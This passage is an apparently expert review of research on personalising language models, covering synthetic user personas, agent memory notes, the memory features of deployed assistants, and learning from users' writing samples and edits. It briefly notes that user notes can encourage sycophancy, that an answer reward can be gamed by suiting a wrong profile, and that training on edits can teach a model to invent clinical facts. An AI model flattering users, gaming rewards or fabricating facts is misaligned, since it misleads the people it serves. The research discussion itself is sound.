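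Diversity among the invented users has a further purpose, borrowed from robotics. Engineers train robots in many simulated worlds, varying conditions such as lighting and friction, in the hope that the real world will fall somewhere within that range. A sufficiently varied set of invented users might cover real people in the same way.

However, refinement may make the invented users too consistent. A real person can enjoy a vegan cake and still book a steakhouse, and may choose differently on another day. A model trained on such consistent users could infer too much from a single choice.

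### Results with synthetic users

Singh and colleagues trained Llama 3.2 3B Instruct and tested it on new questions from synthetic users it had not met in training. GPT-4o judged the answers with the user's persona in its prompt. All win rates are against the original Llama model:

| Method | Win rate |
|---|---|
| Original model with example choices in the prompt | 63.2% |
| Pooled preference training with IPO | 72.4% |
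| FSPO | 82.6% |
| FSPO with a description of the user | 90.3% |
| Original model with the true persona in the prompt | 90.9% |

Pooled training, which used no information about individual users, had a win rate of 72.4%, so it accounted for 22.4 of the 32.6 points by which FSPO exceeded an even split. General training also accounted for most of RLHI's gain. FSPO beat pooled training only when it had enough examples. Its win rate was 72.1% with four and 82.6% with eight.

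The description step closed nearly all of the remaining gap to the model with the true persona. Singh and colleagues conclude that this step effectively recovers the persona, but the comparison doesn't establish that. FSPO had preference training as well as the inferred description, while the other model had only the persona. An incomplete description plus better general training could produce the same score. The researchers would need to give the FSPO-trained model the true persona to separate the effect of the description from that of the training.

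Using GPT-4o as the judge is a further limitation, because it also helped create the personas and chose answers on their behalf. The trained model may therefore have learned GPT-4o's assumptions about what a 70-year-old in Asia wants, whether or not they are correct.

### Fifty people and eleven questions

For the human study, Singh and colleagues recruited 50 people, split evenly across genders and continents, through Prolific, a website for paid research participants. Each participant chose between two answers to each of nine questions, and these choices became the examples in the model's prompt. For each of eleven more questions, the participant then chose between a personalised answer and one from a comparison model. Since nine choices have only 512 possible combinations, the researchers could prepare the personalised answers in advance.

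To make the comparison fair, the researchers randomised the order of questions and answers and had the original Llama model write about 250 words in plain paragraphs, as FSPO did. They also made sure that both answers presented the same number of viewpoints.

FSPO had a win rate of 68.2% against the original model and 72.3% against a model trained to imitate the varied answers in the synthetic dataset. The first result is very unlikely to be due to chance (the reported p-value is about 6 in a billion), although that calculation treats each participant's eleven choices as independent. The second result suggests that participants weren't just responding to the style of the synthetic data.

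Neither result shows that people preferred the answers because they were personal. The human study lacks the most useful comparison, which is with the pooled IPO model. In the synthetic test, that model had a win rate of 72.4% against the original Llama without any information about the user. If real people liked its answers nearly as much, training without personalisation could account for the whole 68.2%. It would also help to show participants answers based on somebody else's nine choices.

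The win rate against the original model was 14.4 points lower with real people than with synthetic users. The gap between the models' Bradley–Terry scores was about half as large, at 0.76 rather than 1.56. Differences between real and synthetic users probably explain part of the drop, but the human study also controlled for length, formatting and the number of viewpoints.

Those controls removed some of the most obvious things to personalise. Jin and colleagues had found that users were divided over whether they wanted short or long answers, but FSPO's participants couldn't express a preference about length. The researchers also chose the questions, partly based on each participant's age group, continent and gender, so the study doesn't show how well FSPO handles requests that people bring themselves.

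It also took place in a single session, so it can't show whether nine choices still reflect a person's tastes a month later, how the model should respond when those tastes change, or whether people tire of answers that keep returning to the same interests. Participants judged recommendations by reading them, without cooking the meals or taking the trips. Singh and colleagues left out political and moral questions, where they recognise that personalisation could create echo chambers.

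On PRISM, which does include such questions, FSPO predicted which answers people preferred with 82.8% accuracy, compared with 61.7% for pooled IPO. This is better evidence that a few choices can reveal something about a real person. But the test involved choosing between existing answers, not writing new ones, and it supports the learning method more than the use of invented users.

### Are invented people too simple?

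Researchers often use personas without checking whom they represent. *Whose Personae?* (Batzner, Stocker and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 63 studies from leading conferences on AI and language. Only 35% discussed how representative their personas were, and 43% targeted an unspecified general population. In 60%, the interactions did not resemble normal use of a language model. For example, people rarely begin a request with a list of their demographic traits.

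Critics often object that invented personas reduce people to stereotypes. Singh and colleagues reply that GPT-4o chooses at random when a persona's preference is unclear, so a persona can end up with a combination of tastes that the model would rate as atypical. This helps only where GPT-4o treats the preference as unclear. If it instead assumes what an older woman would like, for example, that assumption determines the label.

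Some synthetic users have no biography, which avoids biographical stereotypes. One of the benchmarks in *PerSPL* (2026) combines answers rated by people with simulated users who differ only in how they weight the rated qualities. These users are easy to vary, but their preferences can only cover qualities that were rated.

*DeepPersona* (Wang, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) adds much more detail to its invented users. Wang, Zhou and colleagues extracted personal attributes from tens of thousands of exchanges with chatbots and arranged them in a tree of 8,496 entries, with branches such as lifestyle, food preference and vegan. To create a persona, the system draws core traits such as age and occupation from tables rather than letting a language model choose them, because language models tend to default to the majority culture. It then selects about 200 attributes, including some only distantly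 related to the core traits, and has a language model fill them in one at a time so that each is consistent with the profile so far.

Wang and colleagues compared the personas' answers to six questions from the World Values Survey with those of real people in six countries. For the United States, the largest gap between the two cumulative distributions averaged 0.33, compared with 0.58 when a model answered from a simple cultural prompt. A gap of 0.33 means that the share of people at or below some point on the answer scale was still off by 33 percentage points. The quality of personalised answers peaked when personas had 200 to 250 attributes and declined at 300.

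### Profiles from real posts

Li, Zhong and Kamalloo (2026), in *Behaviorally Grounded User Profiles from the Wild for Personalized Alignment*, built user profiles from real people's posts on the social network Bluesky. A language model noted what each post suggested about its writer, removed duplicates and contradictions, and condensed the notes into a short biography. The experiments used 826 such profiles, each based on up to 100 posts. In an automatic check of 50 profiles, the posts supported 88.2% of the individual claims.

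For comparison, Li and colleagues showed a language model some examples and asked it to invent profiles. The invented people were far less varied. The entropy of their countries of birth was 0.92, compared with 3.61 for the Bluesky profiles and 4.33 for the real participants in PRISM. If these figures are in bits, which seems likely from the values for gender, they are equivalent to having about 2, 12 and 20 equally common countries.

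A larger language model then guessed what the person in each profile would like, and Li and colleagues fine-tuned five smaller models on the guesses. They tested the smaller models on real users' records of films, books and news. Training with the Bluesky profiles gave better results than training with the invented ones in 13 of 15 comparisons. Gemma3 4B's F1 score on books, which combines precision and recall on a scale from 0 to 1, rose from 0.309 before training to 0.510 with invented profiles and 0.643 with Bluesky profiles.

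The invented profiles in that comparison came from a very simple prompt. Li and colleagues also tested better ones, but only with two models and the film data:

| Profiles used in training | Gemma3 4B | Olmo3 7B |
|---|---|---|
| No training | 0.388 | 0.012 |
| Simple invented profiles | 0.408 | 0.295 |
| DeepPersona | 0.434 | 0.377 |
| Nemotron-Personas | 0.452 | 0.428 |
| Unprocessed Bluesky posts | 0.430 | 0.427 |
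| Bluesky profiles | 0.456 | 0.437 |

Nemotron-Personas are also synthetic, but they were built to match real population statistics. These personas closed over 90% of the gap between the simple invented profiles and the Bluesky profiles. The flattening objection therefore applies strongly to personas from a simple prompt, but much less to carefully constructed ones. DeepPersona's lower scores suggest that a realistic mix of people may matter more than the amount of detail about each.

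The Bluesky profiles were no better than the invented ones for predicting the choices of PRISM participants. To match PRISM's format, Li and colleagues had to reduce the biographies to categories such as age and birthplace. After that, the labelling model made the same choice for Bluesky and invented profiles in 87.2% of cases.

Music was even harder, and training with either kind of profile made all five models worse at predicting what real listeners would like. Of the items real listeners liked, 56.4% were by an artist already in their history, compared with 24.2% in the data made from Bluesky profiles and none in the data made from invented ones. The training data also had equal numbers of likes and dislikes, whereas 90% of the test items were dislikes.

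The loyalty figures show why a real biography isn't enough to simulate a user accurately. A language model invented the preferences for these profiles of real people, and it missed a simple habit. Kirk and colleagues later measured such differences directly by comparing real participants with simulated copies of them.

Models can also rely too heavily on a profile. When one user asked about hazardous incidents, a model trained on the Bluesky profiles framed its answer around the user's interest in *Barbie* and an anime series.

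### Varying how synthetic users write

Users' writing style doesn't affect FSPO, which uses only their choices, but it matters for methods that learn from conversation, such as training in dialogue with a simulated user. In *PersonaFactory*, Doan, Yukhymenko and Schlag (2026) point out that language models playing users tend to write long, uniform messages in one language.

They generated 743,010 personas, each with a background and a separate writing style. The style specifies habits such as capitalisation, punctuation, emojis, abbreviations and typing errors. The system assigns occupations independently of region because an early version made too many Swiss personas watchmakers or software engineers.

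PersonaFactory then rewrites the user's side of existing conversations in a persona's style while trying to keep the request the same. For a young designer from Bern, "Kannst du Deutsch sprechen?" becomes "chasch du deutsch spreche, ok?" The system also writes new assistant answers to match. The result is 1.24 million conversations in 85 languages.

An LLM judge found that 96.6% of the rewritten messages preserved the user's intent and 67.1% adopted the persona's style. Under a stricter test, only about three-quarters made exactly the same request. The persona's background sometimes changed the question. For a persona who worked on asylum policy, a general question about situations that call for quick decisions became one about asylum cases. Real people who work on asylum policy also ask about other things, so rewrites like this make the simulated users less uniform but turn them into caricatures.

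In a small study with 11 responses, experts distinguished rewritten messages from real ones with 55% accuracy, barely better than chance, but a trained classifier could still tell them apart. The rewritten messages used emojis more often than real users do, and Doan and colleagues suggest limiting each message to two chat mannerisms to reduce this. Rewriting made synthetic conversations more varied but real WildChat conversations slightly less varied.

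To test the effect on training, Doan and colleagues fine-tuned an 8-billion-parameter model on several versions of about 80,000 conversations. The model trained on the original conversations followed 67.9% of the instructions in IFEval. Restyling only the users' messages lowered this to 64.1%, while adding new answers written for those users raised it to 69.7%. The model trained with both changes also adapted its style more closely to the user, but its score on a mathematics test fell from 70.1% to 67.0%. Varying the users' writing therefore helped only when the assistant's answers took account of it.

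## Storing what feedback teaches in a written memory

An assistant with a written memory stores what it learns about a user in notes instead of in the model's weights. The hard parts are deciding what to write down and noticing when a note is out of date.

In *Learning Personalized Agents from Human Feedback*, Liang, Kruk and colleagues (2026) tested a method called PAHF for doing both. They designed it for agents, which are language models that carry out tasks as well as write text.

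### Asking, acting and correcting

For each request, a PAHF agent goes through these steps:

1. It searches its notes about the user for those closest in meaning to the request and the situation.
2. If the request is ambiguous and the notes don't settle it, the agent asks the user one question and stores the answer.
3. It acts on the request, the notes and any answer.
4. If the action was wrong, the user reacts. A language model checks whether the reaction contains personal information, ignores remarks such as "Thank you", and condenses the rest into a short note.
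5. If the new note closely resembles an old one, a language model merges the two and the result replaces the old note. Otherwise the agent adds the new note to its memory.

In one example, a simulated user named Avery asks for a favourite drink when herbal tea, coffee and iced tea are available. The agent's memory is empty, so it asks which drink Avery means and stores the answer, herbal tea. The next time, it brings herbal tea without asking. Avery's preference then changes to coffee, but the agent relies on its note and brings herbal tea again. After Avery says that coffee is now the favourite, the agent rewrites the note and brings coffee at the next request.

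Liang and colleagues also ran the example with parts of the loop removed. An agent that could ask questions but not learn from corrections kept bringing tea. One that could learn from corrections but not ask questions first guessed coffee, because many people like it, and Avery had to correct the agent.

Merging notes can lose information. The agent that couldn't ask questions had also recorded that Avery preferred iced tea when thirsty. After Avery switched to coffee, the agent's notes for the next request no longer mentioned thirst. This omission may have been harmless, since Avery had announced a complete change of preferences and the agent trims its notes to suit each request. But a merged note keeps no record of the text it replaced, so a user could lose an exception without knowing it.

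### Missing notes and outdated notes

An agent can tell that a note is missing and ask a question. It can't tell that a note is outdated, because an outdated note looks just like a correct one. Liang and colleagues prove that, under certain assumptions, an agent that both asks questions and learns from corrections limits the expected number of mistakes to the order of:

```
K + γ · T · m^(−k)
```

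T is the number of requests, K is the number of times the user's preferences change, and γ is the share of requests that are ambiguous. The agent asks k questions about each ambiguous request, and each question has m possible answers that divide the remaining possibilities evenly. If 40 of 100 requests are ambiguous and the agent asks one question with four possible answers about each, it makes about 10 mistakes on those requests, plus about one each time the user's preferences change.

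A single change in a user's preference can lead to many mistakes if the agent doesn't learn from corrections. Suppose the agent chooses between two drinks 100 times, and the user's preference switches once at a random point. An agent that never learns from corrections makes at least 25 mistakes on average, while one that updates its notes after the first mistake makes at most one.

The proof assumes that users answer truthfully and that each correction identifies the right action. It also assumes that the agent never asks a question when its notes seem sufficient. An agent that occasionally checked old notes with the user could discover that one was out of date before making a mistake, but it would interrupt the user more often.

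### Tests with new and changed preferences

Liang and colleagues built two text-based benchmarks. In the household tasks, an agent playing a robot chooses an object, or where to put one, for each of 40 simulated users. These users have unusual preferences that depend on the situation. Alex, for example, likes black coffee but wants herbal tea when drowsy. In the shopping tasks, the agent buys one of three products, or nothing, for each of 20 users. A product is acceptable only if all its listed features are acceptable, and many of the wrong options have just one unacceptable feature.

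The agent started with an empty memory and learned each user's preferences from feedback. Liang and colleagues then tested it on new requests without feedback. After that, they changed the users' preferences, let the agent learn again and gave it a second test. GPT-4o served as the agent and also played the users, although a fixed program judged the purchases. The table gives the percentage of test tasks that each agent completed correctly:

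| Agent | Household, original preferences | Household, changed preferences | Shopping, original preferences | Shopping, changed preferences |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No memory | 32.3 | 44.8 | 27.8 | 27.0 |
| Questions only | 54.1 | 35.7 | 34.4 | 56.0 |
| Corrections only | 67.9 | 68.3 | 38.9 | 66.9 |
| Questions and corrections | 70.5 | 68.8 | 41.3 | 70.3 |

Corrections account for most of the benefit. Adding questions raised test scores by only 0.5 to 3.4 points, and in household tasks the margins of error overlap. Questions helped more during learning, where they reduced the agent's mistakes with users it had just met.

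In the household tasks with changed preferences, the agent that could only ask questions did worse than the agent with no memory. The agent that asked questions had stored the old preferences, so it saw no ambiguity and rarely asked again. The second test was also easier for the agent with no memory, whose score rose from 32.3% to 44.8%, probably because the new preferences were easier to guess. For example, after the change, Alex wants an energy drink when drowsy, which is a more obvious choice than herbal tea.

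In the shopping tasks, every agent with a memory scored much higher after preferences changed, and Liang and colleagues don't explain why, so these figures can't show how much a change of preference lowers an agent's score. Even the full method chose correctly only 41.3% of the time in the first shopping test, compared with 25% for guessing among the four options.

Replacing GPT-4o with GPT-4.1 as the agent raised the full method's household scores to 82.3% and 78.8% but slightly lowered its shopping scores. Changing the system that stores and searches the notes had little effect. The full method beat corrections alone in every combination for which Liang and colleagues report test scores, though sometimes by less than a point.

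The simulated users were easy to learn from because they corrected every mistake during the learning phases, often in sentences such as "now I prefer coffee". Many real users leave without commenting. Liang and colleagues acknowledge that PAHF has no way to handle mistaken or inconsistent feedback. They also compared it only with reduced versions of itself, so the results don't show whether written notes work better than training the model on the same corrections.

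### Rewarding an accurate profile

PAHF relies on prompts to make an existing model write useful notes. Developers can also train a model to write them.

Zhao, Sui and colleagues (2025), in *Teaching Language Models to Evolve with Users*, trained a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model in conversation with simulated users, a method they call RLPA. GPT-4o-mini played each user from a hidden profile and revealed its details gradually. After every message, the model wrote both an answer and its current estimate of the profile, as a list of attributes and values. It received one reward for each, and reinforcement learning maximised their sum. The reward for the profile was:

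```
profile reward = 2 · (number of correct attributes) / (attributes listed + attributes in the true profile)
```

If the true profile has ten attributes and the model lists six, five of them correct, the reward is 10/16, or about 0.63. Wrong guesses lower the reward because they lengthen the list.

For the other reward, GPT-4o-mini judged whether the answer suited the profile that the model had inferred. The answer also had to be natural, relevant, logical, engaging and informative, or the reward was zero. An answer could earn this reward by suiting a wrong profile, so the profile reward was needed to keep the inferred profile accurate.

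On ALOE, a benchmark of personalised conversation, the trained model averaged 73.4 out of 100. The same model scored 8.0 before training and 45.3 after DPO. GPT-4o, prompted to check and revise its own answers, scored 74.6. When the test profiles contained kinds of attribute absent from its training, the trained model scored 52.7 and GPT-4o scored 54.7. A small model can therefore learn to personalise nearly as well as a much larger one, at least for users like these.

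Training with only the profile reward gave a score of 45.5, while training with only the answer reward gave 66.2, so a model can evidently describe a user well and still use the description poorly.

Zhao and colleagues also changed the users' preferences mid-conversation. The DPO-trained model's score dropped from 71.6 to 25.7, while the RLPA model scored 70.3 at the change and 82.4 three turns later. But like PAHF, RLPA depended on simulated users. Its profile reward requires a complete and correct profile to compare against, which nobody has for a real person.

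### Rewarding a useful summary

Nam, Wan and colleagues (2025), in *Learning to summarize user information for personalized reinforcement learning from human feedback*, avoid the need for a true profile. Their method, PLUS, treats a summary as good if it helps to predict what the user chooses. One model writes a summary z from the user's past conversations, and a reward model uses it to score two new answers. Training lowers this loss, where A is the answer the user preferred:

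```
loss = −log σ( r(A | z) − r(B | z) )
```

The summariser's reward is the same quantity without the minus sign. If its summary leads the reward model to give the user's actual choice a probability of 80%, the reward is log 0.8, or −0.22. If the summary is useless and leaves the probability at 50%, the reward is −0.69. Training alternates between the two models, so the summariser learns which information helps the reward model while the reward model learns to use the summaries. *RLPF* (2024) had used a similar reward, based on whether a language model could predict a user's next activity from a summary, but it kept the predicting model fixed.

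Nam and colleagues first tested PLUS on invented users who cared about either helpfulness or honesty. With 3-billion-parameter Qwen models, PLUS predicted 69.9% of choices correctly, compared with 58.8% for pooled training. When GPT-4o wrote the summaries and only the reward model was trained, accuracy was 59.3%. A fluent summary by a strong model may omit what matters for the prediction. In a test with cat lovers and dog lovers, one summary from an untrained summariser recorded a preference for "short, factual information" but not which animal the user preferred.

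The gain was much smaller with real people. Nam and colleagues trained on 1,000 PRISM participants and predicted their choices in held-out conversations. PLUS was right 62.9% of the time, compared with 59.8% for pooled training, 60.4% for a user embedding and 60.1% for a reward model given the full past conversations. All the personalised methods predicted poorly for people who had not appeared in training. Singh and colleagues had reported a far larger gain on PRISM for FSPO, which Nam and colleagues did not include in their comparison.

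They also gave the summaries to GPT-4o, whose responses then had a win rate of 72% against its ordinary ones. A reward model judged the responses, given the participants' survey answers about what they wanted from an assistant. The participants never saw the responses, so the 72% shows only that the reward model usually judged them a better match for the participants' stated preferences.

### Text compared with changed weights

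RLPA and PLUS do change weights, but only to teach a model a general skill. The information about each person stays in text that the user could correct. By contrast, if self-distillation has taught a model to write too formally, the user can't fix this by deleting a sentence and has to retrain the model.

People can read a text and still misjudge what a model will do with it. PLUS trains its two models together, so they could come to use a phrase in a way that ordinary readers would not expect. The gains with GPT-4o, which was not part of the training, suggest that most of the meaning is in the words themselves. Nam and colleagues propose letting users edit their summaries but did not test whether the edits worked as intended.

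A model can also apply a correct note in the wrong situation. Liang and colleagues give the example of Kate, whose favourite drink is Coke but who prefers tea when she is sleepy. An agent that has recorded only her favourite will bring her Coke even when she is sleepy. Adding the exception to the notes takes one sentence, whereas a weight update would need enough examples to teach the model both the preference and the exception. But more notes give the model more chances to misuse them. Jin and colleagues found that personas slightly reduced instruction-following, and notes about a user's opinions can encourage sycophancy.

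### What deployed assistants remember

ChatGPT's memory began in April 2024 as a list of saved facts. According to OpenAI's June 2026 announcement, *Dreaming*, these notes tended to go out of date. The newer system reviews past chats in the background and updates its notes, for example by changing a planned trip to Singapore to a past one once the date has passed. PAHF would correct such a note only after the user complained. In OpenAI's own tests, ChatGPT's score for following preferences rose from 55.3% in 2025 to 71.3% in 2026, according to Windows Report's *OpenAI Upgrades ChatGPT Memory With Smarter Recall and Better Personalization*.

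ChatGPT can draw on past chats, saved memories, custom instructions, files and connected apps such as Gmail, according to OpenAI's *Memory in ChatGPT*. Users can read and correct a summary of what it remembers, but the summary is incomplete. The list of sources under an answer may also be incomplete, so users can't always trace a mistaken assumption to its source. The option "Don't mention this again" makes ChatGPT refer to a fact less often without deleting it. To remove the fact, the user has to delete it from the memory, the original chat and anywhere else it appears.

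Claude stores its memory as short files arranged by topic and updates them during the chat. Users can read, edit or delete each file, according to Anthropic's *Claude's memory works everywhere, and you decide what's in it*, published in August 2026. By default, Claude does not store sensitive subjects such as health, religion or politics, though users can choose to include them. It never stores some information, such as criminal history or immigration status. Deleting a chat does not delete the memories that came from it, according to Anthropic's *Use Claude's chat search and memory to build on previous context*.

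Gemini collects prompts, uploaded files, location and information from connected apps, and generates chat summaries and "personalised insights". Google's *Gemini Apps Privacy Notice*, updated in October 2026, adds that some users can review and change a memory summary. Gemini deletes saved activity after 18 months unless the user chooses another period. If human reviewers have read a chat, Google keeps it for up to three years, even if the user deletes their activity earlier.

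The companies have separate rules on training:

- **ChatGPT:** OpenAI may train on chats and remembered information from personal accounts while the setting "Improve the model for everyone" is on. By default, it does not train on content from business and education accounts.
- **Gemini:** Google may use chats to improve its models while "Keep activity" is on. Turning this off also means giving up long-term chat history, as TechRadar's *Gemini warned me humans might review my chats* points out, whereas ChatGPT users can refuse training and keep theirs.
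- **Claude:** Anthropic does not address training in its help page on memory.

Feedback can override a user's choice about training. If a user has turned off "Keep activity" but submits feedback on an answer, Google may use that feedback and the user's chats from the last 24 hours to develop its machine-learning technologies.

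## Learning from a user's own writing and edits

A written memory mostly records what users say they want, but other preferences show only in what people write or how they change a draft. Two methods from 2024 became starting points for learning from these demonstrations. DITTO trains a model on a few samples of the user's writing, while CIPHER uses the user's edits to infer a written description of their preferences and leaves the model unchanged.

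### Many pairs from a few examples

Shaikh, Lam and colleagues (2024), in *Aligning Language Models with Demonstrated Feedback*, assumed that whatever a user has written is better than anything the model would write for the same prompt. Each example can then form preference pairs with any number of model answers, at no further cost to the user. DITTO uses this in four steps:

1. A short round of supervised fine-tuning teaches the model to imitate the examples. It stops early so that the model doesn't memorise them.
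2. The model writes ten answers to each example's prompt.
3. DPO trains the model on pairs made from the examples and the model's answers.
4. After ten training steps, the updated model writes ten new answers to each prompt, and training continues with these added.

Seven examples and four rounds produce 280 model answers. Suppose the user's e-mail opens with "Hey", the first version of the model writes "I hope this message finds you well", and the current version writes "Hi, hope you're well". The training pairs have these proportions:

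- In 70% of pairs, the user's text beats one from the current model ("Hey" over "Hi, hope you're well").
- In 20%, the user's text beats one from an earlier version ("Hey" over "I hope this message finds you well").
- In 10%, a later version's text beats an earlier version's ("Hi, hope you're well" over "I hope this message finds you well").

Pairs of answers from two versions of the model contain nothing the user wrote. They rely on the model improving in each round, which Shaikh and colleagues generally observed but can't guarantee. Leaving these pairs out lowered DITTO's win rate only from 70.1% to 68.1%. Leaving out the comparisons between the user's text and earlier versions' answers lowered it to 63.6%. Generating all the model answers at the start, instead of refreshing them, lowered it to 57.3%.

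### Imitating 20 authors and 16 participants

Shaikh and colleagues trained a separate LoRA add-on for Mistral 7B for each of 20 authors, using seven texts per author. Ten were students who had written e-mails and blog posts on controversial topics, and ten were journalists. They used GPT-4 to judge which of two generated texts was more like a real text by the author. In a check of this method, GPT-4 correctly distinguished a student's text from another student's on the same topic 81.8% of the time.

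They also recruited 16 people, many of them PhD students, who each supplied four example e-mails. The participants then compared e-mails from five methods on two new tasks, without knowing which method had produced which. Each figure below is a method's average win rate against the others in its column:

| Method | Students | Journalists | Participants |
|---|---|---|---|
| DITTO (Mistral) | 71.7% | 82.5% | 68.8% |
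| Supervised fine-tuning (Mistral) | 56.8% | 73.9% | 55.5% |
| SPIN (Mistral) | 51.6% | 62.1% | – |
| Examples in the prompt (Mistral) | 46.9% | 40.4% | – |
| Examples in the prompt (GPT-4) | 63.9% | 53.7% | 51.6% |
| Prompt written by the participant (GPT-4) | – | – | 46.9% |
| No examples (GPT-4) | 31.9% | 19.4% | 27.3% |
| No examples (Mistral) | 27.3% | 18.1% | – |

As in the FSPO study, the participants judged texts meant for them. One participant had replaced GPT-4's polite e-mail about a film with a rambling one full of slang. DITTO's e-mail about a lentil recipe had a similarly chatty tone but much less slang.

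The comparison with supervised fine-tuning is the most informative, because both methods used the same examples. DITTO won 88 of its 128 comparisons, and supervised fine-tuning won 71. But the study didn't test a model trained on another participant's e-mails, so some of DITTO's advantage may come from avoiding stock phrases that hardly anyone likes, such as "finds you well", which GPT-4 often used.

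The training also reduced the share of problems that one author's model solved on a programming test, from 31% to 13%. Switching off the add-on during programming tasks restored the original score.

### Inferring preferences from edits

Gao, Taymanov and colleagues (2024), in *Aligning LLM Agents by Learning Latent Preference from User Edits*, proposed a framework called PRELUDE, in which an agent drafts a text, the user edits it, and the agent tries to reduce the editing needed in future. The cost over T rounds is:

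```
total cost = Σ_t Δ(y_t, y'_t)
```

Here y_t is the draft in round t, y'_t is the edited version, and Δ is the Levenshtein distance, the smallest number of tokens one must insert, delete or replace to turn one text into the other. Measured in words instead of tokens, the distance between "Best regards, Ines" and "Thanks, Ines" is 2, for one replacement and one deletion.

CIPHER is their method for reducing this cost:

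1. It finds the most similar documents from earlier rounds, up to five in the best version, and retrieves the preference inferred for each.
2. A language model merges these preferences into one description, and the agent writes a draft with it in the prompt.
3. The user edits the draft.
4. If the changes are substantial, a language model infers a preference that would explain them. Otherwise, CIPHER keeps the description it has just used.
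5. It stores the result for later rounds.

The users were simulated. GPT-4 first decided whether a draft suited a hidden preference and edited it only if it did not. The preference depended on the type of document. Summaries of Wikipedia articles had to use bullet points, for example, while summaries of film reviews had to use questions and answers. The agent had to work out the type for itself. The table gives the total cost over 200 documents for the best version of each method:

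| Method | Summaries | E-mails |
|---|---|---|
| No learning | 48,269 | 31,103 |
| One preference inferred from all past edits | 57,915 | 26,852 |
| Similar past edits in the prompt | 38,560 | 30,949 |
| CIPHER | 32,974 | 8,391 |
| True preference in the prompt | 6,573 | 1,851 |

CIPHER reduced editing by almost a third for summaries and by 73% for e-mails, but its drafts still needed four to five times as much editing as those written with the true preference. Using a single preference for all documents made summaries worse than no learning at all, so retrieving similar cases was essential. CIPHER's most common failure was in interpreting edits; for instance, it often missed that the user wanted a brief text.

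Gao and colleagues ran only small checks with people, who applied assigned preferences instead of their own. Three people left 60% of CIPHER's summaries unedited, compared with 76.7% of those written with the true preference.

### When people do the editing

*A comparison of human and LLM-simulated participants in a writing style task* (Gröner and Chiou, 2026) ran a simplified version of PRELUDE with both GPT-4o and people as editors. It compared a model that learned nothing from edits with one that had past edits in its prompt and one that kept a running list of inferred preferences. With GPT-4o as the editor, both learning methods needed less editing than the model that didn't learn after one round, then stopped improving.

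Adding past edits to the prompt brought no significant improvement in a test with 30 people. The list of preferences brought a significant improvement, but only eight people tested it, and all of them seemed to have mainly cut sentences without rephrasing anything. Gröner and Chiou suspected that fatigue was the reason, and concluded that neither method had helped.

GPT-4o's edits were also more extreme and more consistent than people's. When the audience was young children, its edited summaries averaged 157 tokens and people's averaged 88. The human experiment has serious weaknesses. It excluded more than half of the 64 people who finished, assigned each participant an audience to write for, and left out CIPHER's search for similar documents. It gives reason to doubt that the savings in simulation would carry over to real users, but because of these weaknesses it doesn't show that CIPHER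 fails with them.

People's tendency to make small edits also affects training. *Principled Fine-tuning of LLMs from User-Edits* (Misra, Pacchiano and colleagues, 2026) points out that an edit provides a text to imitate, a preference pair and a cost. Imitation works well if users fix everything, but if they fix only part of a draft, the model learns to reproduce the remaining faults. A preference pair only requires the edited version to be better than the original.

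They tested this with two simulated editors, a thorough one that applied every hidden preference and a partial one that applied only some of them each time. For summaries, the average edit distance, relative to the draft's length, was 0.95 before training. Imitation lowered it to 0.54 with the thorough editor's data but only to 0.93 with the partial editor's. DPO alone lowered it to 0.83 with the partial editor's data but raised it to 1.08 with the thorough editor's. Combining the two losses gave 0.21 and 0.36. For e-mails, DPO alone did about as well as the combination or better.

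These models learned from 20,000 edited summaries or 10,000 edited e-mails. Someone editing ten e-mails a day would need nearly three years to reach 10,000, so the results apply more directly to a group with shared preferences than to one person.

### Edits that add information

Real edits also contain facts that the model could not have known. *Actionable Feedback* (Jeong, Byun and colleagues, 2026) examined 30,000 medical notes that an AI product had drafted and clinicians edited. It estimates that over 45% contain at least one edit that the model's input doesn't support. For example, a doctor might add a test result that nobody mentioned in the recorded conversation. A model trained to produce the edited note from the original input would learn to invent test results.

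Because real clinical edits are not public, Jeong and colleagues trained models on edits that GPT-5.5 generated from real hospital summaries. Training on all the edits brought the models' drafts closer to clinicians' drafts but increased unsupported content. Removing unsupported and personal edits kept much of the improvement and largely avoided that increase.

The personal edits they removed include choices between bullet points and prose or between full terms and abbreviations. These edits, like the complaints filtered out of chat logs, are what a personalised model needs. *DoubleAgents* (2025) describes an e-mail assistant that instead learns from changes to format and style and ignores changes to content, such as dates. The assistant therefore avoids learning false facts, but it could miss a lasting preference about content, such as always stating a price.

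### Better use of writing samples

In *Aligning LLMs by Predicting Preferences from User Writing Samples*, Aroca-Ouellette, Mackraz and colleagues (2025) criticise PRELUDE's reliance on edits because the agent's draft influences what the user writes, and because an acceptable draft provides no information about how to improve it. Their method, PROSE, learns from texts that the user writes independently. It attempts the same writing task, compares its draft with the user's version, revises its description of the user's preferences and tries again, up to five times. It then splits the description into separate preferences and removes those that the user's other samples don't support. *PREDICT* (2024) introduced an earlier version of this approach.

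In tests with GPT-4o as the user, an LLM judge scored how well texts matched the hidden preferences, from −2 to 2. These are averages across four models:

| Information in the prompt | Score |
|---|---|
| None | −1.00 |
| CIPHER's description | 0.14 |
| PROSE's description | 1.07 |
| The user's writing samples | 1.37 |
| PROSE's description and the samples | 1.49 |
| True preferences | 1.83 |

PROSE improved greatly on CIPHER. Showing the model only the user's writing samples worked better still, but a description takes up about a tenth of the space that the samples do. In 69.4% of comparisons, sixteen people preferred texts written with both the description and the samples to texts written with the samples alone, though the texts were for invented users.

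DITTO's training may be unnecessary with a stronger model. *Tuning-Free Personalized Alignment via Trial-Error-Explain In-Context Learning* (Cho, Sharma and colleagues, 2025) replaces that training with a longer prompt. Its method, TICL, has a model attempt a text the user already wrote and explain how the attempt differs in style from the original. TICL then adds the failed attempt and the explanation to the prompt, along with the user's samples.

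On the datasets used to test DITTO, TICL with Claude 3 Sonnet had win rates of 79.5% and 91.5% against DITTO. Claude achieved 74.0% and 86.5% with the samples alone, so much of the advantage came from replacing Mistral 7B with a better model. The judge, GPT-4o, preferred TICL's texts to the authors' real ones slightly more than half the time. An imitation can't be more like an author's writing than the author's own texts, so this probably shows the limits of the judge.

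Studies of professional authors suggest that training still matters when human experts judge the writing. In *Can Good Writing Be Generative?* (2026), expert readers strongly preferred human writing to imitations by a model with examples in its prompt, but they preferred the model's imitations when it had been fine-tuned on the author's books. In *Readers Prefer Outputs of AI Trained on Copyrighted Books* (2025), readers preferred the AI's style to that of expert human writers for 29 of 30 authors. Most people have not written several books that a model could be trained on, and *Catch Me If You Can?* (2025) found that models still struggled to imitate everyday writers from a few samples.

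### Which features matter to the user

An example of a person's writing has many features, but it doesn't show which ones they would want repeated. *Eliciting Human Preferences with Language Models* (2023) illustrates this with someone who likes articles about tennis, where a few examples might not show whether they would also enjoy a satire about the sport.

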